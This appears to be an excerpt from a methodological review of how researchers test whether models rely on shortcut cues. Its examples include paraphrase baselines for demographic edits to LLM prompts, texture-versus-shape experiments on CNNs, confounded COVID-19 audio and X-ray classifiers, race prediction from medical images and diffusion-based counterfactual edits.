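Every edit changes more than the feature it targets. When an investigator changes a patient from a man to a woman, the words, their frequency and the grammatical links between them also change. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, call such an edit a compound treatment, a term from causal inference for an intervention that makes several changes at once.

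Editing one feature can also change what else the input implies. Arcuschin and colleagues found that QwQ-32B accepted 4 percentage points more job applicants when their résumés mentioned Spanish, although the job description asked for no languages. Speaking Spanish also hints at a person's background, and a follow-up experiment suggested that ethnic or cultural associations influenced the model's decisions beyond the effect of knowing another language.

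Other edits change only the wording, and models can be sensitive to almost any rewording. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions where gender should not affect the diagnosis. The 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they instead paraphrased one sentence in each question, the model changed 14.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 70-billion-parameter version changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase. That 1.4-point difference was significant at the 5% level, but it is only about a fifth of the 7.4% effect that the gender swap alone would suggest.

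The comparison is fair only if the paraphrase changes about as much text as the edit. On one medical question, Llama 3.1 8B flipped 6% of its answers when paraphrases changed 5% of the text and 14% when they changed 60%. Yang and colleagues therefore matched each paraphrase to its edit by the share of text changed, usually to within half a percentage point.

They used this baseline to re-examine a study that had reported that medical models were sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. The data covered 100 patients and three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient should visit a clinic. The four kinds of edit were swapping gender, removing it, adding hesitant phrases and adding colourful language. With two Llama models and five measures of change, there were 120 tests. Only five were significant, all involving colourful language and the smaller model.

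Yang and colleagues found that rerunning the same prompt was not an adequate substitute for paraphrasing it as a baseline. The edit changed the output by more than the model's run-to-run variation in 14 of 24 comparisons, but 12 of those 14 effects were no longer significant when they compared the edit with a paraphrase.

These null results do not show that gender has no effect, because 100 patients are too few to detect a small one. If a gender swap produced nine flips in one direction and five in the other, the effect would be four percentage points, as large as many that Arcuschin and colleagues report, but McNemar's statistic would be only 1.1, too low to be statistically significant. Yang and colleagues add that a paraphrase may change the meaning, which makes the baseline harder to beat. Their procedure can still detect a very strong effect. When they asked "Is this patient male?",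 swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's.

The objection also applies to UNMASK, which has no paraphrase baseline. Its NLI edits started from training examples that already had the cue's label. The models probably gave that label a high probability already, so almost any rewriting was more likely to lower the probability than to raise it. The tiny shifts on film reviews show that rewriting does not always have this effect, but they come from a different task. A paraphrase that kept the cue would be a better control.

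### Why the direction of a change helps

Any sensitivity to wording raises the flip rate, because the rate counts changes in both directions. When signed shifts are averaged, changes in opposite directions can cancel, leaving the average near zero unless the edit pushes answers in a particular direction.

Swapping in both directions also removes any constant effect of editing. Suppose every edit shifts the log-odds of "professor" by c, and changing a man to a woman shifts them by a further β. Swaps from man to woman then give an average shift of c + β, and swaps from woman to man give c − β. Half the difference between these averages is β, because c cancels.

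Yang and colleagues swapped the subject's gender in both directions in 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. For Qwen3-32B, the gender swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. But making the subject a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, and the chance of this arising from noise was negligible. The model therefore depended on gender, but the log-odds typically varied by 15 to 20 between biographies, so a shift of 0.5 rarely changed its answer on this task.

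A signed shift still needs a control if all the edits go the same way, because paraphrasing can also shift the output in one direction. Yang and colleagues also tested two Llama models on 70 decisions about people of different ages, genders and races. Some edits raised the log-odds of a favourable decision by as much as 1.0, but none of the 14 demographic comparisons was significant when measured against paraphrases of the same size.

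### Controls in a study of emergency patients

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) asked five models to rate the urgency of emergency patients on a five-point scale. They built 9,346 pairs of case descriptions that differed only in the patient's gender and first name, with both names typical of the same racial group. They decided before the experiment to attribute differing ratings in up to 5% of pairs to chance. All five models exceeded that threshold, and Young and Matthews concluded that all were systematically sensitive to gender.

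They also ran a "blind" condition, which removed the name, age and gender from both versions and made the pronouns neutral. The two versions should then be identical, so any remaining flips ought to be random variation between runs. In the table, the ratio is the number of flips that made the woman's case less urgent divided by the number that made the man's case less urgent:

| Model | Flip rate, swapped | Flip rate, blind | Ratio, swapped | Ratio, blind |
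|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 | 1.22 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 | 1.00 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 | 0.99 |

For DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron, the flip rate in the main experiment was about the same as, or lower than, the rate on inputs that should have been identical, so it is no evidence that these models depend on gender. The blind condition is an imperfect control, because cases without an age may be harder to judge and produce more random flips. Young and Matthews measured random variation directly only for Gemini, where 2 of 499 repeated cases received a different rating. Gemini's flip rate of 11.7% is well above that, so Gemini depends on the name, the gender or both.

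DeepSeek's figures imply about 765 flips against women and 356 against men, a net effect of 4.4 percentage points. Blinding made flips equally common in both directions but no less frequent overall, as we would expect if gender had a real effect on top of a large amount of noise. Nemotron flipped more than three times as often as DeepSeek, but its net effect was only about 1.8 points, in the opposite direction.

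Young and Matthews then tested the two parts of the edit separately. Changing only the patient's gender flipped 11.0% of DeepSeek's ratings, and changing only the name, to another typical of the same gender and race, flipped 9.9%. The flip rates were similar, but the ratios were 1.57 for gender and 1.02 for the name. Changing both gave a ratio of 2.15, so the name seems to strengthen the effect of gender even though it has little effect by itself.

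In the same experiment on Gemini, changing the gender alone flipped 19.2% of ratings and changing the name alone flipped 18.5%, but changing both flipped only 11.7%. Young and Matthews interpret this as an interaction between name and gender. However, they ran the gender-only and name-only edits through a different service from the original cases, and the number of outputs they report implies that they did not rerun the originals on the new service. A simpler explanation is therefore that the change of service caused many of the flips. Their repeated cases could not reveal this because both runs used the new service.

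An average can also hide an effect that appears only in some cases. Gemini's ratio was 0.91 for patients aged 18 to 44 and 2.13 for those aged 65 or over. For patients with chest pain, DeepSeek rated the woman's case as less urgent in 91 pairs and the man's in 10. Investigators who suspect that a cue matters only for certain inputs should test those inputs separately and count each group as a further hypothesis when correcting for multiple tests.

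## Experiments in which two visual cues conflict or one is suppressed

Image classifiers are said to rely on a well-known shortcut: they use texture instead of shape, so a network recognises a cat by its fur. This works on most photographs but could fail on a shaved cat. Young and Matthews could change a patient's name without changing the rest of the record, but it is harder to change only an animal's texture in a photograph. Researchers have reached different conclusions about this shortcut depending on how they tried to do so.

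Most of the evidence concerns convolutional neural networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. CNNs scan an image with small filters and combine the results over many layers.

### Cats with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) first tried removing texture. Networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes and line drawings, but their training had included no such images, so unfamiliarity could explain the failures. The researchers therefore made more natural-looking images in which shape and texture indicated different classes, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They used style transfer to combine 160 photographs of objects with 48 images of textures, all of which four networks had classified correctly. This produced 1,280 images, five for each combination of 16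 shape classes and 16 texture classes. The researchers excluded from the analysis the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same class.

shape share = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Answers that name a third class do not count. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Their shape share was 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a standard CNN, and 17.2% to 42.9% for the other three networks.

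Geirhos and colleagues then retrained ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which every photograph had the texture of a randomly chosen painting. Its shape share rose to 81%, so this type of network can learn to prefer shape. Geirhos and colleagues suggested that ordinary ImageNet training leads networks to rely on texture as a shortcut because texture is usually enough to identify the class.

### How much texture the images contain

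Style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, kept a trained ResNet-50 as it was and changed only the test images. They first replaced the background with white and then also shrank the object. The last two columns of the table follow from the shape shares and from how often the network gave either answer:

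| Test images | Shape share | Shape answers, of all images | Texture answers, of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4% | 14% | 52% |
| White background | 66.3% | 44% | 22% |
| White background, object at 50% size | 87.7% | 50% | 7% |
| White background, object at 25% size | 89.1% | 38% | 5% |

The same network thus looks strongly biased towards texture or towards shape, depending on the images. When Wolff and Wolff faded the original background back in, the preference for texture rose steadily. However, a white background also makes the object's outline stand out, so masking strengthens the shape cue as well as weakening the texture cue. Geirhos and colleagues had confined texture to the object in another way, by filling a silhouette with it. The networks still preferred texture on those images, but less strongly. Wolff and Wolff reply that a silhouette lacks the contours inside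 an object, which are part of its shape. It is not obvious which version is the fairer test.

The bottom row of the table shows a problem with the score. Shrinking the object from 50% to 25% raised the shape share slightly, although the network named the shape less often. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a model getting the shape right on 8% of images and the texture on 2% has the same shape share as one getting 80% and 20%.

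They also found that people often could not identify the textures. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, 88 participants scored 0.73 when naming the shapes in the original images and 0.29 when naming the textures. People may therefore have preferred shape partly because they could not recognise some of the textures.

The list of permitted answers also affects the measured balance between shape and texture. When Kim and colleagues let CNNs choose from all their classes, average accuracy was 4% for shape and 21% for texture. With a restricted list, it was 20% and 30%, which raised shape's share of the combined accuracy from 16% to 40%.

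### Suppressing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) lists three faults in the original experiment. First, the texture images contained shape cues. A "bottle texture", for instance, was a picture of many bottles side by side. Second, the texture filled the background as well as the object. Third, the icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape. An earlier control by Geirhos and colleagues partly answers the third objection. They told ten other people to ignore shape and choose the texture, and these people still showed a substantial preference for shape. The answer is only partial because they used the same icons.

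Burgert and colleagues replaced the conflict with a different experiment. They took 800 photographs in 16 classes and suppressed one kind of information at a time. To disrupt global shape, they cut each photograph into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces. For local shape they used a 6×6 grid. For texture they used a bilateral filter, which smooths away fine detail but mostly spares edges. Twenty people took the same test and chose from written class names instead of icons. The scores are accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals:

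| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (newer CNN) | 95% | 65% | 93% |
| EfficientNet (CNN) | 87% | 24% | 89% |
| ViT (transformer) | 93% | 64% | 92% |
| CLIP ViT (transformer trained on captions) | 96% | 76% | 95% |

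On this test, the standard ResNet50 performed fairly well without texture but badly without local shape. Training the same architecture with modern methods more than doubled its score without local shape, but EfficientNet did no better than the standard ResNet50. Removing colour made little difference to most of the networks.

The comparison with people puts the networks at a slight disadvantage. Burgert and colleagues counted a network's answer as correct only if it gave the right class a probability above 50%, whereas people simply picked a class. When they accepted the network's most probable class instead, the score with local shape suppressed rose from 28% to 36% for the standard ResNet50 and from 65% to 75% for ConvNeXtV2, which brought ConvNeXtV2 almost to the human level.

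### Winning a conflict and being needed

Both results could be correct, because the experiments measure different things. The conflict test measures preference, meaning which cue wins when the two disagree, and the suppression test measures reliance, meaning how much accuracy falls when a cue is removed. Suppose a program classifies by texture whenever it recognises one and uses shape only when it does not. Shown a cat with elephant skin, it always answers "elephant", so its shape share is zero. If we remove the texture from an ordinary photograph of a cat, the program uses shape instead and loses no accuracy.

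Human results also differ between the two kinds of experiment. People followed shape in 96% of conflicts, yet they kept 97% of their accuracy when Burgert and colleagues shuffled the nine pieces of each photograph. The standard ResNet50 kept 83%. People more likely did better because they can recognise an elephant from its trunk or skin when its outline is gone than because they use global shape less than the network does. The cues are redundant, as they were for the either-cue program, so a high score with one cue suppressed does not show that the cue is normally unused.

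A shortcut does most harm when its cue points to the wrong answer, and the conflict test reproduces that situation more closely than the suppression test does. It also shows more directly that the model depends on the cue. In an example from Geirhos and colleagues, ResNet-50 gave the original photograph of a cat a 71% probability of being a tabby, and the version with elephant skin a 64% probability of being an Indian elephant. The suppression test is more useful for predicting how the model will behave when the cue is missing, as in a blurred photograph.

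Kim and colleagues in effect also test whether each cue is enough by itself. Their image set, REFINED-BIAS, presents shape and texture in as pure a form as possible. For each cue, they average 1/r, where r is the rank of the right class among all the model's answers, so a model gets 1 for putting it first and 1/2 for putting it second. An investigator therefore needs the model's full ranking, not just its top answer. The texture share of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 was 0.49 on these images, compared with 0.77 on the original conflict images. But Kim and colleagues chose classes with a distinctive shape or texture and aimed for cues that were equally easy to recognise, so the design favours an even balance.

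### How clean the suppression was

The suppression test has its own faults, some of which Burgert and colleagues acknowledge. By their measurements, the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture signal, while the 6×6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape signal. Because so much texture remains, a model tested on filtered photographs can seem less reliant on texture than it is. The two percentages are also not on a common scale. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, show that shifting a picture sideways by five pixels sharply lowers the shape measurements, although the object looks the same.

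Shuffling a photograph also adds unnatural straight seams. Burgert and colleagues measured the effect of these seams by copying them onto the unshuffled originals. With an 8×8 grid, the standard ResNet50 kept 54% of its accuracy with the seams alone and 7% after actual shuffling. ConvNeXtV2 kept 91% with the seams alone and 35% after shuffling. Shuffling therefore reduces accuracy more than the seams alone do, but the seams account for a large part of the older ResNet50's loss, though some of that may come from the contours they interrupt.

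Training on similar images may explain some of the newer networks' advantage. The modern training procedure for ResNet50 blanks out rectangles in the training photographs and pastes in rectangles from others. A network trained this way has already learned to handle patchwork images, so its rise from 28% to 62% does not necessarily mean it relies less on local shape in ordinary photographs.

The choice of photographs also matters. Burgert and colleagues mostly used those that a ResNet50 classified with the most confidence, which probably contain several strong cues, so that losing one does little harm. When they ran the test across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the network kept an average of 62% of its accuracy with texture suppressed, compared with 80% in the main test, and 24% with local shape suppressed. Texture therefore matters more than the main result suggests, partly perhaps because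 many of the 1,000 classes are similar. Local shape still mattered more than texture in 88% of classes.

### Replies from the other side

Jiang and colleagues argue that a fair comparison needs edits that do equal damage. To measure damage, they describe each image by a fixed set of numerical features that do not come from the networks under test. They then calculate how well these features separate the classes:

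J = spread between classes / spread within classes

damage = 1 − J(edited images) / J(original images)

One study suppressed texture with Gaussian blur and shape with a wavy distortion, each at many strengths. When the two distortions damaged the images equally, all five CNNs tested lost more accuracy from blur. The study concludes from this that these networks rely more on texture than on shape.

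Matching the damage may not be what reversed the conclusion, because Jiang and colleagues also replaced both edits. Before any matching, at the one pair of settings they report in detail, four of the five CNNs already did worse with blur than with distortion. ResNet50 kept 64% of its accuracy with blur and 72% with distortion. Blur is less selective than the bilateral filter. By Burgert and colleagues' measurements, it also removes about a third of the shape signal, so it would also hurt a network that relies on small contours.

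The damage score also has a weakness, because Jiang and colleagues fitted it to the same 800 images that they then edited, using up to 512 dimensions. With so many dimensions, some of the separation between classes will arise by chance in those images, and an edit can destroy that separation without removing anything useful. They acknowledge that their conclusion depends on the edits, models, images and features they used.

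*CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026) criticises the main conflict experiment for putting texture in the background and the main suppression experiment for removing each cue only partly. Kayyam trained small networks on simple images in which squares always had stripes and circles always had dots, so either cue was enough to classify them. When Kayyam reversed the pairing, the networks classified by texture. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so the conflict and suppression results agreed.

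Kayyam attributes this result to the architecture of CNNs, but a network without convolution also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, which suggests that the images were at least partly responsible. Texture filled the texture-only images from edge to edge, and Wolff and Wolff found that covering a larger area gives a feature an advantage. In their experiments with artificial shapes, textures and colours, a small CNN relied on whichever feature covered more pixels, and showed no general bias towards texture once they took size into account.

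Larger studies still find that networks rely on texture. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) used 120,000 images of three-dimensional objects, shown from many angles with their textures replaced, and concluded that networks rely on texture more than people do.

### Texture or small pieces of shape

Part of the disagreement is about what to call texture and what to call shape. Geirhos and colleagues claimed that CNNs use local textures instead of global shapes, and counted a crowd of bottles as a texture. Burgert and colleagues found that a standard CNN needs intact detail at a scale larger than a sixth of the picture's width, and called this local shape. The outline of one bottle in the crowd could be called either texture or local shape. Both results fit a network that depends heavily on parts of an object and much less on how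 those parts are arranged. Kayyam's *Position* paper likewise argues that evidence for the use of shape usually reflects local fragments.

How much a network relies on texture also varies with the subject of the images. Burgert and colleagues found that removing texture reduced performance more for networks trained on satellite images than for those trained on everyday photographs. One might expect this when the classes include fields and housing, for which texture may be a legitimate cue rather than a shortcut.

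A high shape share does not show that a network recognises whole shapes. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested how well models use the arrangement of an object's parts. Across models, this ability accounted for only about 41% of the variation in preference for shape over texture. Training on images with substituted textures raised that preference but had little or no effect on how well models used the arrangement of parts. The retraining that raised ResNet-50's shape share from 22% to 81% may therefore have taught it to ignore texture without teaching it to recognise whole shapes.

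## Studies of medical data in which the suspected cue cannot be edited

Some suspected cues, such as how a study recruited its patients or which hospital took a scan, may affect many details of a recording or an image at once. Researchers cannot change these facts the way they can change a patient's gender in a written record or smooth the texture in a photograph. To test whether a model relies on such cues, they usually have to regroup the natural data they already have.

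### COVID-19 in coughs and speech

During the pandemic, many researchers trained models to detect COVID-19 from a person's cough or voice. *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening* (Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues, 2022) found 93 such papers, 44 of which reported scores above 0.90. The usual score was AUROC, on which guessing gives 0.5. Coppock and colleagues collected recordings for the British government of 67,842 people coughing, exhaling and reading a sentence aloud. Of these people, 23,514 had tested positive. The best model scored 0.846 on people held out of training at random.

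Coppock and colleagues suspected that much of this success came from how the volunteers were recruited. Some came from the national testing service, which mostly tested people because they had reported symptoms. Others came from a survey that tested a random sample of the population, and they were more often uninfected. In the combined data, the correlation between having symptoms and being infected was 0.66, compared with 0.15 in a general population with 2% infected. A model could therefore do well by detecting whether someone was ill, whatever the illness.

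Recruitment explains only part of that difference, because the correlation also depends on the proportion of people who are infected. In one test, Coppock and colleagues assume that 65% of infected people and 20% of others have symptoms. At those rates, the correlation is about 0.15 when 2% of people are infected and 0.45 when 35% are, as in their data. Recruitment could account for the remaining rise from 0.45 to 0.66.

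The researchers could not edit the symptoms out of a recording, so they used matching, a standard method in epidemiology. They sorted people into groups that shared the same recruitment source, gender, ten-year age band and answers about six conditions, such as cough, sore throat and asthma. From each group they took equal numbers of infected and uninfected people, which left 907 of each. In this matched set, someone who knew only those facts could do no better than guess. The model's AUROC was 0.619.

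The models that scored 0.846 and 0.619 were trained on different selections of the data, so their scores are not strictly comparable. A better comparison is between the second model's scores on two test sets. It scored 0.619 on the matched set and 0.733 on a set built to resemble the general population, in which 65% of infected people and 20% of others had symptoms. A rule that predicts infection whenever a person has any symptoms would score 0.5 on the matched set and (1 + 0.65 − 0.20)/2, or 0.725, on the other. The model's score is also higher on the general-population set, as we would expect if it mostly detected symptoms.

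A similar calculation works for *Sounds of COVID-19* (Han, Xia and colleagues, 2022), which reports symptoms in 84% of infected and 49% of uninfected participants. A rule that labels anyone with a symptom as infected would score about 0.675 on a group with these proportions, close to the 0.68 and 0.66 that two audio models scored.

### What matching leaves open

The score might instead have fallen because matching changes which people are in the test, and infected people without symptoms could be harder to detect. In that case the model should do better in groups with symptoms, but Coppock and colleagues found scores consistent with about 0.62 in every group. They also matched on several factors at once, so their result cannot separate the effect of symptoms from the effects of age, gender and recruitment source. Age and gender probably contributed little to the fall from 0.733, because the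 general-population set was already balanced on both.

COVID-19 causes coughs, so whether hearing a cough counts as a shortcut depends on the model's purpose. Coppock and colleagues argue that a useful audio test must detect something people cannot report themselves, because a questionnaire is simpler. On the general-population set, a model given only symptoms and personal details scored 0.757, and adding the audio raised this to 0.787. The gain is small but too large to be due to chance, so the recordings contained something that the questionnaire missed.

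This extra information might not be a sound specific to COVID-19. Matching balances only what researchers have measured, and a yes-or-no answer about coughing leaves out how bad the cough is. Infected people might also have recorded themselves in different surroundings from uninfected people. To look for such factors, Coppock and colleagues replaced each infected person's recording with the most similar one from an uninfected person. This should have removed any sound specific to the disease, but a simpler model's AUROC fell only from 0.60 to 0.55, still above the 0.50 expected by chance. They take this as suggestive but not conclusive evidence of unmeasured factors.

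The comparison with a questionnaire is more important for later models. *SympCoughNet*, from 2025, takes reported symptoms as input along with the cough, so its overall accuracy cannot show what the sound contributes.

### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) studied X-ray models whose developers had often taken all their COVID-19 images from one source and all their other images from another. Any difference between the sources then predicted the diagnosis perfectly. Matching was impossible because no hospital had patients both with and without COVID-19.

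DeGrave explained in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that the developers had generally published instructions for building their models instead of the models themselves. DeGrave and colleagues therefore built replicas, which may not behave exactly like the originals.

DeGrave and colleagues trained models on each of two datasets and tested them on the other. One dataset combined 408 COVID-19 images from scientific papers and websites with 112,120 images from a single American hospital. The other came entirely from one region of Spain, but its positive and negative images still belonged to separate collections. The AUROC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 in one direction and from 0.995 to 0.70 in the other. The models therefore lost 47% and 60% of their margin over random guessing, which has an AUROC of 0.5. A news report by the Allen School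 (2021), where the researchers worked, described the drop less precisely as accuracy falling by half.

The outside images might have been harder to classify, as with the drop from MNLI to ANLI. Papers tend to print X-rays with obvious disease, whereas the Spanish patients had tested positive in a laboratory and might have had clear lungs. DeGrave and colleagues checked this by counting a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the gap remained. Simpler models did no better on the outside images either. Other differences in image quality could still matter, but these checks make a shortcut the more likely explanation.

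A good score at an outside hospital would not have ruled out a shortcut. Networks trained to recognise a patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam had AUROCs of about 0.95 or higher on outside data. If men were more likely to be infected at both the training and outside hospitals, a COVID-19 model that relied on sex would benefit from that shortcut at both.

### Which evidence needed access to the model

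The outside tests needed only the models' outputs. To find out which parts of the images mattered, DeGrave and colleagues first made saliency maps, which colour each pixel by its estimated influence on the answer. This step also needed the models' gradients, because they used a variant of Integrated Gradients. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, the corners of the image and the diaphragm.

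They also trained image generators to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. This step used only the two collections of images, so by itself it could show only that shortcuts were available in the data. The generators altered the lungs, but also the letters and the borders. When the researchers gave the altered images to the COVID-19 models, the models usually switched their answers. This test again required only the models' outputs, but it could not show which alteration was responsible because so many things had changed at once.

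For stronger evidence, the researchers edited one feature at a time and measured how the model's predicted probabilities changed. In one example, they replaced the letter on a COVID-negative image with the letter from a positive one. The log-odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, which raised the probability from about one in a million to 50%. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only four had a larger effect. The opposite swap lowered the probability for the positive image only from over 99.9% to just under 99%. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of another negative image raised the log-odds by about 6.5, but the probability stayed below 1%.

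The guess that the letters mattered came from saliency maps here, but an investigator with black-box access could have made the same guess and run these edits. The edits show that the model depends on particular traces of where an image came from, but the hospital itself could not be edited, and it leaves other traces too.

*Mask of Truth*, published in 2025, reports tests in which researchers masked parts of medical images. The test scores gave strong evidence that networks used irrelevant regions of chest X-rays. The scores showed no sign of a shortcut on eye photographs used to detect glaucoma, but the paper warns that a network may still use the wrong feature within the right region.

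Before testing any diagnostic model, researchers can also check whether such cues predict the labels in a dataset, though this doesn't show whether a model uses them. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks designed to respond to a particular cue, such as sharpness or contrast. These networks could separate positive from negative images in COVIDx, an early public collection, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

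### Race in medical images

Sometimes investigators know what a model can predict but not how. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists generally believe is almost impossible to see in an X-ray. For Black patients, the networks had AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.99 on chest X-rays from the same datasets as their training images, and 0.96 to 0.98 on X-rays from other datasets.

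Gichoya and colleagues then went through possible explanations. For several of them, they measured how well the suspected cue could predict race without the image:

| Information | AUROC from the information alone | Best AUROC from the images |
|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Recorded diagnoses | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Breast density | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 | 0.81 |
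| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.65 | 0.99 |

None of these scores is close to the score for the images, but each row tests only the recorded version of a cue. Body-mass index is a single number, while an X-ray shows the shape of the ribs and shoulders and where the fat lies. A low score for body-mass index therefore does not rule out body shape as a cue.

The researchers also tried removing information from the images. Clipping the brightest pixels, which mostly show bone, left AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94, though some bone may have remained. No particular part of the image was necessary, and one ninth of it was usually enough for nearly full performance. Networks could still predict race from X-rays filtered until radiologists could not recognize them as X-rays. Blurring reduced AUROCs to 0.64–0.72, and adding noise reduced them to 0.74–0.80.

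In several of these experiments, Gichoya and colleagues trained new networks on the altered images. A new network can learn a different cue if the usual one is missing, so its success shows that information about race is available in many places, but not which cues the original network used. The original network may have used several redundant cues.

A network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases scored only 0.75, which fits less well with the conclusion that diseases do not explain the predictions. The main text does not discuss this figure. The score might have fallen because balancing a dataset usually means discarding many images, or because disease does contribute to the predictions. In support of the conclusion, networks still scored above 0.91 on patients with no recorded disease.

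Gichoya and colleagues could not identify any feature that explained the result, but they say a combination of features might be partly responsible. A process of elimination works only if the list of candidates is complete, and nobody can list everything an X-ray contains.

Follow-up studies have not settled which cues models use to predict race. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted race less accurately from heart ultrasound videos and did not transfer well between institutions. Its experiments suggest that the networks first detected known differences between the patient groups, then inferred race from those differences. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs*, found that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, so the cues that reveal race are not always specific to images.

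Gichoya and colleagues also suggest that diagnostic models use race to produce different outcomes for different groups. Their experiments show only that race is available to such models, and the unequal error rates that earlier studies found could have other causes.

### Beans and beer

Researchers can also test whether a model can predict something that an image should not reveal. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks on knee X-rays to predict whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, the networks predicted bean avoidance "with moderate accuracy", although beans are not thought to affect how a knee looks on an X-ray.

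The networks could succeed by recognising where or how an X-ray was taken. For example, if two clinics saw equal numbers of patients, and 70% of patients at one avoided beans but only 30% at the other, a network that recognised only the clinic would have an AUROC of 0.70. Hill's hospital, Dartmouth Health, reports that the networks used cues such as differences in equipment and site markers. When the researchers tried to remove these cues, they were only marginally successful, and the networks learned other patterns. One network could also learn to identify the year an X-ray was taken.

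*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* argues that the task should have been impossible for a model with any real understanding, but a person who recognised the clinic and knew the local diet could also beat chance. Drinking habits and knee size both differ between men and women, so a network might also infer beer drinking partly from anatomy rather than from equipment alone.

An implausible target is most useful as a control for a plausible one. If one network predicts knee surgery no better than another predicts whether patients eat beans from the same images, the surgery score is poor evidence that the first network has found signs of disease. A higher surgery score would be better evidence, but the network could still be identifying the clinic, since surgery rates may also differ between clinics. The comparison cannot show whether a particular surgery model uses the clinic, because the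 bean model is a separate network.

The result matters for other knee research because the X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study of knee disease. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression*, a review from August 2026, found that 32 of 33 studies had trained their models on the Initiative's data. Some of these used MRI scans, which may not contain the same cues. A second test set from the Initiative would probably share many of the cues.

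### Editing X-rays with image generators

Image generators can now edit some cues that once had to be studied indirectly, such as pacemakers. Pacemakers are more common in people with heart disease, so a model may use one as a sign of an enlarged heart. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports that "wiring" was one of the top concepts a model that takes both images and text used to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays. The concept covered pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads.

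Weng, Pegios and colleagues, in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2024), developed a way to add or remove objects such as pacemakers in X-rays. Their method adds noise to an X-ray and then removes it in steps. At each step, a separate network that recognises pacemakers guides the image towards or away from showing one, and a mask confines the changes to a small area. Testers then need only the outputs of the model under test for the original and edited X-rays.

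To check the method, Weng and colleagues trained disease models on data in which 100%, 75% or 50% of diseased patients had the device. Healthy patients had the opposite proportions, so the device was uninformative at 50%. These are the average changes in the predicted probability of disease, in percentage points:

| Device and disease | Diseased patients with device | Change ignoring direction | After removing device | After adding device |
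|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker, enlarged heart | 100% | 36 | −40 | +26 |
| | 75% | 15 | −14 | +3 |
| | 50% | 12 | +1 | +2 |
| Chest drain, collapsed lung | 100% | 13 | −4 | +22 |
| | 75% | 7 | −1 | +10 |
| | 50% | 3 | +1 | +2 |

The direction of the change is again more informative than its size. If we ignore direction, the average effect of removing a pacemaker differs by only three points between the 75% and 50% models. But removal lowered the 75% model's probabilities by 14 points on average and barely changed the 50% model's average.

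The small averages at 50% also suggest that the edits did not consistently change the heart. A generator might have learned that pacemakers go with large hearts and shrink the heart while removing the pacemaker. Weng and colleagues tried to prevent this with the mask and by training the guiding network only on diseased patients. If the edits had still changed the heart consistently, the 50% model's predictions should have shifted in a consistent direction.

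Removing chest drains worked less well. It lowered the predicted probability of disease by only four points, even for the model trained on data in which every diseased patient and no healthy one had a drain. Yet that model's AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.65 on a test set where drains were no longer associated with the disease, so it must have relied heavily on the drain or on something that accompanied it. The edits may have left traces of the drain, or other signs may have been enough for the model to predict disease. An investigator who only removed drains could have missed this shortcut, but adding them raised the probability by 22 points.

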